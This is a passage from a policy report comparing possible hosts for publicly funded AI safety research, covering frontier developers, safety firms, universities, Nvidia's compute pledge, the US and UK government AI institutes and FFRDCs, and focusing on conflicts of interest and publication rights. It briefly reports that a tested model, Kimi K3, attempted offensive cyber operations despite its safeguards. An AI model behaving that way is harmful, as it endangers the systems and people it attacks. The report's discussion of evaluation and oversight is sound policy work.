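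A public funder could improve on the terms. The access agreement can list the data before the grant starts, so that the company cannot drop an awkward part of the study halfway through. The funder can also include the same right to disclose redactions that METR has, and let a second reviewer, perhaps at a government institute, read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a grant agreement can secure a confidential reader without a subpoena.

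### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei wants arrangements of this kind to become standard. In his September essay, he called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for American legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development.

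Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October, and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Evaluators have practical reasons to want this. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would presumably benefit from more such work, but the o3 study supports its point because the study's result depended on intermediate versions of the model.

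Gyges (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It told journalists that it had about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. It takes no cash from developers but accepts tokens that are worth money. Some of its funding came through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, which gets its money mainly from investors in Anthropic. Anthropic could also end METR's access whenever it liked.

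METR's later work partly answers these concerns. METR criticised Anthropic in public, which an evaluator beholden to the company might not have done, and a team of two or three people produced a useful estimate. The concern about staff numbers still applies to continuous supervision of a whole company, but a research project needs only enough people to answer its own question. A government grant could also replace donations from people with a stake in a developer and pay for tokens at the normal price.

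Legislation could deal with the threat of withdrawal, because a developer could not opt out, but it is uncertain whether Congress will act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected to the September version because it would let the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's points suggest that a government should choose and pay the evaluators itself, though they don't show that embedded evaluators are a bad idea.

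Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, raised a more fundamental objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). An auditor checks claims against settled standards, but the study of how humans might lose control of AI has hardly any. Developing them requires evidence that many researchers can examine, which private judgements by a few trusted evaluators cannot replace. Six weeks later, METR had to ask readers to trust its judgement on much of the evidence about Anthropic.

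Embedded evaluation is therefore at best a partial template for a research funder. Evaluators mainly check what a company has done or claimed, whereas a research host needs to choose its own questions and publish methods that others can reuse. A developer is also unlikely to give 60 separate grant-holders the access that it gives one evaluator. Most projects would need more limited access, such as to a few named models for a fixed period.

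### Other large firms

Large firms that do not train frontier models have some strengths that METR lacks. A consultancy like Accenture has audited accounts, secure offices and plenty of staff. Firms in other industries may have evidence that AI developers do not. A maker of hospital software, for instance, may know how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion from an AI tool.

Companies' conflicts of interest vary. A cloud supplier may own part of a developer or sell it computing power, and a consultancy may earn fees for installing a developer's models for clients. A food manufacturer that studies AI failures in its own factories may have no such ties. Anthropic's test for its evaluators is a sensible starting point for judging these conflicts, if the funder applies it to every developer whose models the host will study.

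Additionality also depends on the project. A large firm can usually afford £450,000, and if the study solves a problem in its own business, it should pay. If the study mainly benefits other organisations, as with a public record of AI failures across many hospitals, the firm has much less reason to fund it alone.

### Small safety companies

A small safety company may be unable to do a project without a grant of, say, £450,000. These firms have few other products to protect, and some have done the kind of work that governments want to fund. Apollo, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The objection that the work would happen without public money is therefore weak for most of them, although a funder should still ask whether a customer has already paid for it.

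Testing companies can depend heavily on AI developers. Apollo ran evaluations for all the major AI laboratories in 2025, according to its own history. A testing company that needs developers for access, income or both has a reason to avoid offending them, even if it owns no shares in any of them. A funder should ask each applicant how much of its income comes from developers, and whether any developer can veto what it publishes.

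Legal form is a poor guide to these differences. In January 2026 Apollo left its non-profit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. Under a rule like the Challenge Fund's, which listed only academic institutions and non-profits, the same people doing the same research could have lost their eligibility. But a rule that admitted public benefit corporations and barred other companies would do little to keep developers out, because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Google DeepMind and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

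The safeguards inside such companies also vary. According to Luthien, another small safety company that has changed its form, Apollo reserved two board seats for independent directors responsible for its mission and paid its former non-profit a fair market price for intellectual property. Luthien's own charter provides for a director chosen by an outside guardian of its mission, but the company has postponed that appointment and set no deadline. A drafter who wants to rely on such a seat should ask who, if anyone, occupies it.

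### Four choices for the drafter

A funder can choose differently for developers, other large firms and small safety companies. Limits on subsidies may narrow the choice further.

| Choice | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admit on the same terms as other hosts | Small companies with no significant ties to a developer | The funder may miss ties that arise later |
| Admit with conditions | Small companies that work for developers; large firms whose project mainly benefits others | Conditions need checking, and a rich company can refuse them |
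| Admit only as an unpaid collaborator | Developers that supply models, data or staff time | The company can limit access or redact results |
| Bar | Developers, where the funder cannot secure acceptable terms of access | The funder loses research that only a developer can make possible |

Unpaid collaboration is the best default for frontier developers. The project still gets access, the funder avoids paying for work that the developer might have done anyway, and another organisation reports the results. Because the developer signs no funding agreement, the host needs a separate access agreement with it, which the funder should see before awarding the grant. An exception makes sense where the developer would bear real costs for work of little commercial value to it, such as having its engineers support outside teams. The funder can then pay for the engineers' time through the host.

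A complete bar makes sense for research that needs nothing from developers, such as mathematical theory or work on models that anyone can download. For other research, the drafter should decide whether the bar covers unpaid help as well as hosting. If a government had funded the o3 study under a rule that barred developers only from hosting, Apollo could have hosted it and OpenAI could still have supplied the models. A bar on all participation would have allowed only the experiments on downloadable models.

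## Universities as hosts

Most funders treat universities as the default host, partly because a university has usually passed administrative checks that a new charity still faces. A better reason is that universities do not sell AI models, so they normally lose nothing when their researchers publish bad news about one. This argument is weaker in AI safety than in most fields, because academics may rely on AI companies for computing power, access to models and sometimes part of their pay.

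### What a university adds

Academics build their careers on publications, and a head of department who tried to suppress an embarrassing paper would break a strong professional norm. Anthropic, by contrast, had a contractual right to remove non-public information from METR's study of its research. But an academic team that accepts confidential data from a developer may also have to show the company a draft and negotiate cuts, so a funder should read the access agreement even when the host is a university.

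Peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is a weaker argument for university hosts, because companies and non-profits submit work to the same conferences. Reviewers also cannot rerun an experiment on a model they cannot obtain. The main difference is that academics have a stronger incentive to go through peer review, since they need accepted papers to get a job, while a company can simply publish its results on its website.

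Universities also have ethics committees, which matter when people take part in the research. A team testing whether a chatbot can talk users into false beliefs needs someone to check that participants consent and learn the truth afterwards. A small non-profit would have to set up a committee or use another institution's. However, these committees mainly protect participants and may have little experience judging whether a paper on defeating a model's safeguards would help criminals.

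Training researchers is the advantage of universities that other hosts find hardest to copy. A grant to a university can produce both findings and people who know how to continue the work. Many of these people will leave for AI companies. The public still gains something if they join a safety team there, but the university has to start again with a new student.

### BOLD and SOFAIR

Britain's newest large awards to university hosts are for two AI labs that EPSRC chose in June 2026.

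| | BOLD | SOFAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab | Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab |
| Host | University of Oxford | University College London (UCL) |
| Leader | Jakob Foerster | David Barber |
| Partner universities | UCL, Imperial College London | Cambridge, Oxford, Edinburgh |
| Main aim | New ways for AI to learn, using less computing power | Open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware |

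The government's press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* (2026), presented the two labs as a way to spread AI through businesses and public services, and neither is mainly a safety lab. But they show how a British funder picks a university to run a large programme, and both have since become part of a plan for safety research backed by the chipmaker Nvidia.

The labs' £60m is a maximum. UKRI announced about £8m for each lab at first, and EPSRC held back the rest, as much as £44m, pending an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI's call for applications, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, sets a target of confirming the outcome by the start of February 2027. Paying in stages suits a single-host programme well because the funder can see whether the host hires good people and works well with its partners, which no entry test can show, before committing most of the money.

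EPSRC based its eligibility rule on UKRI's general one. The lead organisation needed standard eligibility, and the consortium had to include a body that can award degrees. An independent research organisation such as the Alan Turing Institute could therefore, in principle, have led a bid with a university as its partner. Researchers "solely based in an industrial establishment" could not apply. Because of the word "solely", a professor who also worked part-time for an AI company still could.

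Lead organisations also had to demonstrate "world-leading expertise", an AI strategy and an ability to attract industrial partners. EPSRC listed these under eligibility, although they are matters for expert judgement. The last requirement works against independence, since a university with few company ties would have found it harder to meet. Over the life of the award, EPSRC expects partners to contribute substantially in cash or in kind, for example by endowing professorships, topping up academics' salaries or hosting them on company premises.

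The EPSRC rule's requirement for industrial partners makes sense for labs that are supposed to help British industry. In a safety fund, the same requirement would favour applicants with the industry ties that the funder ought to worry about. A drafter who borrows the rule should leave this requirement out or limit it to firms with no stake in the findings.

BOLD has taken up the invitation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes a plan to "multiply" the government's investment through industry partnerships and to create spin-out companies. By September the lab's collaborators included Nvidia, its rival AMD and the cloud company Nscale, according to the university. Nvidia was therefore already a collaborator before its much larger offer in October.

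### Nvidia's $250 million pledge

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised British AI safety researchers $250m worth of computing capacity (trend.at, *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*, 2026). The company will provide about $50m worth a year for five years through British cloud companies that use its chips. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London among the beneficiaries. At $1.30 to the pound, the pledge is worth about £190m, three times the government's maximum award to the two labs.

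Researchers will use the computing NVIDIA has committed to study the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the security of open models, and defences against real-world threats, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Such experiments can need a lot of computing; the o3 study, for example, involved retraining 144 models. A university group that can do only a few runs may be unable to tell a real effect from chance.

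The government's own offer, made in EPSRC's call, guaranteed a lab the equivalent of 2m GPU-hours a year, or about 230 GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) running day and night. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's $50m a year would buy 20m hours, ten times as much. The real figure will depend on how Nvidia prices its gift, which several institutions will share.

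Computing does not solve the universities' other problems. It cannot pay an engineer's salary, and it does not open up a developer's unreleased models.

The pledge could also make the labs dependent on Nvidia. The company sells chips to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting AI enough to keep buying it. It also releases its own open models, and open-model security is one of the planned research topics, so an unwelcome finding could embarrass Nvidia directly.

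Nvidia's gift also fits oddly with the labs' original purpose. BOLD aims to train AI with less computing power, and SOFAIR aims to make AI run on ordinary hardware. If they succeeded on a large scale, customers might need fewer of Nvidia's most expensive chips. Even if Nvidia doesn't interfere, its gift can pull the labs the other way, because when computing is free and staff are scarce, researchers will favour experiments that use a lot of computing.

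How serious this is will depend on terms that Nvidia had not settled when it announced the pledge, including which cloud companies would take part. Carrillo reported that Imperial did not say which projects or departments would benefit. A funder should want to know who allocates the computing, whether Nvidia can see or delay results, and how much notice it must give before withdrawing. The pledge lasts five years and the public award six, so a lab that builds its research around the donated computing could lose it while the lab still has staff and students to support.

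Public computing offers some protection. Researchers can apply for it through UKRI's *AI open access call*, although the leader of an academic project must be an employee at lecturer level or above. But the government can reschedule the labs' work on public machines for a national crisis or another priority. EPSRC promises notice and help with rescheduling. No one has publicly promised as much for Nvidia's capacity.

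Researchers who use public machines still rely on Nvidia's technology. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful computer, contains 5,400 Nvidia chips, according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. But Nvidia has already sold those chips and cannot take them back if it dislikes a paper, which matters more to a safety funder than who made them. The funder would be sensible to pay for enough public computing to finish each project's core experiments and treat donated capacity as an extra.

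### Second jobs, pay and pace

Professors may have strong commercial interests in AI even if their university has no AI model to sell. Yann LeCun, for example, kept his professorship at New York University while running AI research at Facebook. Professors with such second jobs can teach their students how companies train models, though their contracts may stop them from sharing the most useful parts. They also have a personal reason to avoid findings that would hurt their other employer. Eligibility rules that apply only to the host do not address these ties, but disclosure rules can reveal them.

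Academics also start companies. Nvidia said in 2025 that many researchers at leading British institutions "are also entrepreneurs", and UKRI has promised both new labs targeted support for spin-outs. A university that owns shares in a spin-out has an indirect financial interest in what it sells. This conflict of interest is usually narrow. A stake in a robotics firm, for example, gives Oxford little reason to play down a flaw in a chatbot. The conflict is much stronger when a professor uses a public grant to test a safety tool that their own start-up sells.

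Low pay is a more general weakness at universities. The minimum stipend for a doctoral student on a UKRI grant is £21,805 in 2026–27, far less than AI companies pay the engineers they compete to hire. EPSRC has suggested that industry could top up academics' salaries, which would narrow the gap but make those academics partly dependent on companies. A safety funder could pay the supplement instead. Even a few well-paid research engineers would help, because students and lecturers seldom have time to maintain complicated software.

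Universities can also be slow to recruit. BOLD was still looking for senior fellows on 2 September, ten weeks after the government announced the award. Ten weeks is not long for an academic appointment, but METR completed its whole period of work inside Anthropic in eleven. EPSRC's timetable contributed to the delay, since it planned for the research to start on 1 May but the award was not announced until late June. A funder should favour a team that already exists, whatever kind of organisation employs it, when the question is about a model that its developer may replace within months.

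Security is harder on a campus, where visitors come and go and thousands of students connect their own devices to the network. This makes little difference to BOLD's planned work, because the lab intends to publish its software and model weights. But a funder would need to see a separate, secure facility if a developer lent a university the weights of an unreleased model.

### Paying scientists instead of universities

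The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wants to shift the US federal research budget, about $200bn a year, away from colleges and "legacy institutions" and towards individual scientists and faster-moving new organisations, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*. The office set out the plan in *Science: A New Golden Age* on 21 July 2026. AI is a core focus, but the stated reason is competition with China rather than safety.

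Agencies would have to change their own rules to pay individuals directly. The NSF, for example, does not fund most unaffiliated researchers, although its 2026 consultation gave it a chance to relax that rule. Unless it does, it can favour particular scientists but must still send most of their funding through an organisation.

A funder that awards fellowships to individuals may still require a host. UKRI's Turing AI Global Fellowships go to named researchers, who must spend at least half their working time on the fellowship. But UKRI requires an eligible British organisation to act as host throughout and to show that it has at least £25m of active funding. A promising young institute might find this harder to satisfy than the requirements for an ordinary grant.

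If a funder really does pay a scientist directly, somebody still has to take on the host's duties:

| Duty | Without a host |
|---|---|
| Repaying misspent money | The scientist is personally liable, and may be unable to pay |
| Keeping records for audit | The scientist keeps them, or pays an accountant |
| Employing assistants | The scientist becomes an employer, with payroll and pension duties |
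| Ethics review | The funder has to provide a committee or find one |
| Investigating misconduct | The funder investigates, since there is no employer to do it |
| Protecting sensitive models or data | The scientist needs a secure workplace, which few people have at home |

These problems are manageable for a mathematician who needs only a salary. The funder can pay a small sum each month, so little money is at risk at any time, and the mathematician can move house or country without asking a university to transfer the grant. But someone with £450,000 and three assistants would probably set up a company or charity to limit their personal liability. The funder would then be dealing with a host after all, but one with no accounts or track record.

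Direct funding also leaves researchers more exposed to the government. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the day after the White House published its plan, members of Congress questioned the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1bn in held-up NSF grants. They also discussed a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Kratsios said NSF awards would remain merit-based. When a grant is late, a university can often keep paying a researcher for a few months, but a scientist without a host may have to give up the project. Such a scientist also has no institution to argue on their behalf if their findings annoy the government.

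Individual awards work best for small, theoretical projects. For larger ones, a grant that the scientist can take to another eligible host offers much of the same freedom. The Alignment Project did not allow such transfers, but a funder could if the new host passes the same checks.

### Which research suits a university

Universities are strong hosts for mathematical theory, experiments on downloadable models, and attempts to repeat other people's findings. This work doesn't require a developer's permission and benefits from open publication. Universities are also well placed to study AI's effects on people, because they can combine computer scientists with psychologists or doctors and already have ethics committees. A funder whose main aim is to increase the number of safety researchers should nearly always involve a university.

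Universities are weaker hosts for research that depends on unreleased models, because the developer can refuse access or attach conditions. They are also a poor choice for work that produces dangerous details, such as instructions for making a weapon, and for urgent tests unless a suitable team is already in place.

Universities are weak at long-term maintenance, which is easy to overlook. Safety researchers need someone to update shared tools and test sets whenever new models appear, but this work brings few publications, and the student who wrote the code will graduate. BOLD is trying to overcome some of these limits by combining five research groups into one lab with shared infrastructure. If it works, a university will be able to host projects that now need a company's engineering team.

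## Government institutes and national laboratories as hosts

Research that might produce a working recipe for a weapon is hard to place at a university, and a government institute is the obvious alternative. Its staff can hold security clearances, so they can compare a model's answers with classified information about pathogens, nuclear materials or hostile hackers. An academic without a clearance may see that a chatbot's advice on growing a virus is plausible but have no safe or legal way to find out whether it would work.

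A government institute also has no shareholders and no AI model to sell, but the political leaders it answers to can change what it studies, stop it from publishing or remove its director. By most accounts, all three have happened to the US government's AI testing centre since 2025.

### What a state body can do

Governments have more standing than universities to ask AI companies for access. Under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the US Department of Commerce made its centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. According to the department, the centre's tasks included reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 went further, with a proposal that no university could expect developers to accept. *Promoting Advanced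 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes the order as a plan to vet advanced models for national security risks 30 days before release.

An institute with a permanent testing team can also work fast. In July 2026 the American centre and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and issued a preliminary assessment the same month. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna, 2026).

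The government's power over companies can also make them wary. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, and the company disabled access to them. Whether or not the centre's tests contributed to that order, a developer that shows the centre an unreleased model is showing it to the department that can restrict its sale. That threat may make some companies cooperate and others hide their most worrying results. A funder considering a government host should ask whether the same department regulates the companies, and who outside the research team can see what they hand over.

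Low pay is another weakness. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, which is low for an experienced AI engineer. AISI's senior hires from AI companies suggest that interesting work and good access can make up some of the difference.

The American centre has less to offer. It receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 40 would leave no money for computing.

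### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute and its British counterpart tested a model before its release, and the US institute also wrote guidance for developers. One draft, listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), covered the risk of deliberate misuse of powerful models.

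In June 2025 Lutnick reorganised the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and Lutnick said that standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI kept testing models, but with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

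The leadership then became unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. Khanna writes in his letter that "many" believe the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the reason. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna also cites reports that the White House forced Fall out, but elsewhere in the letter he writes that Fall resigned, so Burns is the clearer example of political interference. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre.

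Between mid-August and mid-October the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not indicate a change of subject. The host of a three-year project that started at the institute in January 2025 would have had three names before the end of the project's second year.

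### The move towards the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters summarised the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

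On 8 November AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

All the important claims about political control rely on unnamed sources. These include the claims in an earlier Wall Street Journal story about publication, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

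| Claim | First reported by | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on models | Wall Street Journal, June 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre around April | The Information, October 2026 | A senior Commerce Department official |
| Three senior officials will move to the White House | The Information, October 2026 | A White House official |
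| Officials received a request to report informally to a White House office | AP, November 2026 | Two former government officials |

The October and November stories are similar enough to make closer White House control likely, especially since one relied on a serving official and the other on two former officials. They are weaker evidence about what form that control takes. The three officials may have moved, or the plan may have shrunk to an informal reporting line.

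There is a reasonable case for closer ties between the centre and the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Others told AP that proximity to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps increase its small budget of $10m a year. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the tech industry.

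Both sides could be right, since a centre can gain money and influence while sharing less with the public. Sharing less may be acceptable for a unit whose main job is to warn the president about dangerous models, but it is a serious fault in a research host, because other scientists cannot use or check findings that the White House does not release.

### What the centre stopped publishing

NIST continued to post the centre's work after June, so AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's list of updates includes assessments of Kimi K3 and of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November, after AP's story, the centre requested comments on a draft about measuring "uplift" (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). In AI safety,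 uplift usually means the extra ability a model gives its user, for example in making a weapon.

The gap seems to be in reports on American models, since all the evaluations on NIST's list from after June are of Chinese models. Khanna also complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in the Chinese models, although the administration's own plan had asked for that research.

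Publishing only some results may mislead readers more than publishing none. Someone who sees only the faults of Chinese models could easily conclude that American ones are safer, even if the centre found similar faults in both. The administration may have good security reasons for withholding some results, but outsiders cannot tell whether a result was withheld for security or because it was embarrassing.

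Politicians from both parties have objected. In June, Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter questioning the reported order to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna asked why officials had blocked reports and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

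In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish. To protect its research, Congress would also need to require publication, set a deadline for it and limit the grounds for withholding results.

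### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has had an easier time, although its formal position is not much stronger. It is part of DSIT and has no separate legal identity, so ministers can redirect it. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

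The name change did not end AISI's work on alignment. AISI opened the Alignment Project five months later, and it still tests models with the American centre. A new name is therefore a poor guide to the future of an institute's research. Budget, leadership and publications are better guides, and AISI has done better than CAISSI on budget. But AISI's budget also depends on ministers, and a future government could treat AISI as the Trump administration has treated CAISSI.

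AISI does research as well as giving grants, so its scientists can judge whether a proposed experiment would work and tell applicants which problems matter in practice. But they may prefer proposals that extend their own research, and a scientist who hopes for a grant may hesitate to criticise AISI's tests. A funder can reduce both problems by having outside reviewers score the proposals and by funding some attempts to repeat AISI's findings.

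AISI's two roles also create a less obvious conflict of interest, because it tests OpenAI's models while running a fund to which OpenAI contributed. There is no sign that the gift influenced any test, but DSIT should hold its own institute to the disclosure rule it sets for grant recipients.

AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so it could not be a host in the usual sense even if the rules admitted it. DSIT would be signing a funding agreement with itself and could reclaim misspent money only from itself, so all it can do is give AISI a budget. Another funder, such as a foreign government, could sign an agreement with DSIT, but would then depend on the department to enforce the terms against its own staff.

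A drafter who wants to admit state bodies should therefore distinguish those that are separate legal entities from those that are not. The drafter would also be wise to bar any institute from hosting projects under a fund it manages.

### How an FFRDC works

A contractor runs an American FFRDC for a federal agency, called the sponsor, which pays for the centre and is responsible for its overall use. The contractor employs the staff, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, the Department of Energy owns the site and a company called Triad National Security runs it. Other FFRDCs work in buildings that belong to the contractor, so every sponsoring agreement must specify who owns what if the relationship ends.

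Two versions of the rules are in use. The codified text, as of March 2026, is *Part 35* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US government purchasing. The government has also issued a rewritten version in its *FAR Overhaul*, which Defense Department contracting officers have had to use since February under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The government is now turning the interim rewrites into permanent rules, one batch at a time, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The two versions are nearly the same on FFRDCs, but a drafter should still ask the sponsoring agency which one it follows.

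Under both versions, a university, a group of universities, a non-profit or an industrial firm may run an FFRDC. The FFRDC must be an autonomous organisation or a clearly separate unit of its parent. These rules do not automatically exclude an AI developer. However, if the centre were to test the developer's own models, the developer would struggle to meet another requirement, that the centre be free of organisational conflicts of interest.

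The centre must also act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsor. In return, it gets unusual access to government staff and facilities, and to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material. For AI safety research, that data could include classified threat reports or technical records that a developer supplied with a model it sold to the government.

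Because this access would give an FFRDC an unfair advantage, the rules limit its competition with private firms. The older text says only that the government does not intend an FFRDC to use its privileges to compete, while the rewrite forbids this. Both bar an FFRDC from competing with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The FFRDC's parent organisation may still compete through its other operations. An FFRDC may work for agencies other than its sponsor only when private firms do not offer the work.

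An FFRDC therefore could not bid against a testing company such as Apollo Research for a federal contract to evaluate a model. As more companies learn to run these tests, an FFRDC's natural role will narrow towards work that needs secret data or special facilities.

Setting up a new centre takes time. The sponsor must show that no existing organisation can meet the need effectively, have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, and get the agency head's approval. The rewrite also requires a public notice inviting comments, at least 90 days before the contract action. Before spending defence money on a new centre, the agency must send Congress a report and wait 60 days. An agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor must review the centre before renewing the agreement.

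FFRDCs are also an awkward fit for a grant programme. US agencies may use contracts only when the main purpose is to buy something for the government's direct benefit or use, and should use grants to support research for other public purposes. Testing models for the defence department fits a contract, whereas a general study of how models deceive people fits a grant. The NSF usually bars FFRDC researchers, so a new fund that wants them to apply should say so.

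### AI safety work at the laboratories

FFRDCs already do some AI safety research, though none of the long-established ones has it as a main mission. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI began a joint study of how AI models might help people with laboratory biology and what risks that poses. Anthropic later worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, on a tool that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. These projects suit the laboratories because few other places have staff who know which biological or nuclear details are dangerous.

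*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's draft guidance on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. Seven of its nine named contributors worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs several federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), including NIST's centre for cybersecurity. They probably contributed through that centre. If so, NIST has already used an FFRDC to staff AI security work that it publishes under its own name.

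### Would an FFRDC be safer from politics?

An FFRDC would give researchers some protection that CAISSI's staff lack, but mostly by making interference slower.

| Political decision | Institute inside a department | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the director | Officials can do it directly | The contractor employs the director, but the sponsor can press for a change |
| Change the basic mission | An announcement may be enough | The sponsor must repeat the steps for setting up a centre |
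| Stop a publication | Officials can order it | The contract decides; the federal rules give the centre no right to publish |
| End the work | Ministers or Congress can cut the budget | The sponsor can decline to renew, and Congress can cut the budget sooner |

The most useful protection is the one for the mission. Lutnick changed the AI Safety Institute's purpose with a press statement. A sponsor that wanted to change an FFRDC's basic purpose would have to show again that nobody else could meet the need and, under the rewritten rules, give the public 90 days' notice. A determined administration could still make the change, but researchers and Congress would have time to object.

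These centres are weakest at protecting publication. Their duty of independence helps when a company wants a favourable result, but much less when the sponsor wants findings withheld. A centre must disclose its affairs to the sponsor, and the head of the sponsoring agency decides whether it continues, so a contractor with five years of income at stake has a strong reason not to object.

A funder can fix part of this in the sponsoring agreement, because the rules specify what the agreement must contain at a minimum and allow additional terms. The agreement could let the centre publish after, say, 60 days unless the sponsor identifies specific classified or dangerous details, and let it disclose that the sponsor removed something. METR had a similar right to disclose redactions in its study of Anthropic. Choosing a sponsor that neither promotes the AI industry nor restricts its exports would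 also help, which would rule out the Commerce Department.

An FFRDC cannot replace a competent government institute, because the sponsor needs its own experts to judge the work. An October commentary from Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argued that the government must rebuild its expertise immediately. An agency that relied on a contractor instead could end up with research that nobody in government could question.

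A new FFRDC would be far too elaborate for most AI safety grants. An existing laboratory is a good choice for a project that needs classified data, and a government institute is a good choice for urgent tests whose first audience is the government. If only part of a project is secret, the funder can split the project. A laboratory could test whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, while a university uses harmless examples to study why the model's safeguards failed. The university can publish its findings without waiting for a government department to approve them.

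## Independent non-profits, and the UK call that barred companies and universities

An independent non-profit has no shareholders and is not part of a government department, so it avoids the most obvious pressures on companies and state institutes. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the most sensitive safety research needs such hosts. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI. He was also scientific director of the ARIA programme that in 2025 offered £18m to a single non-profit and barred companies and universities from hosting the work.

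### Bengio's case for independent laboratories

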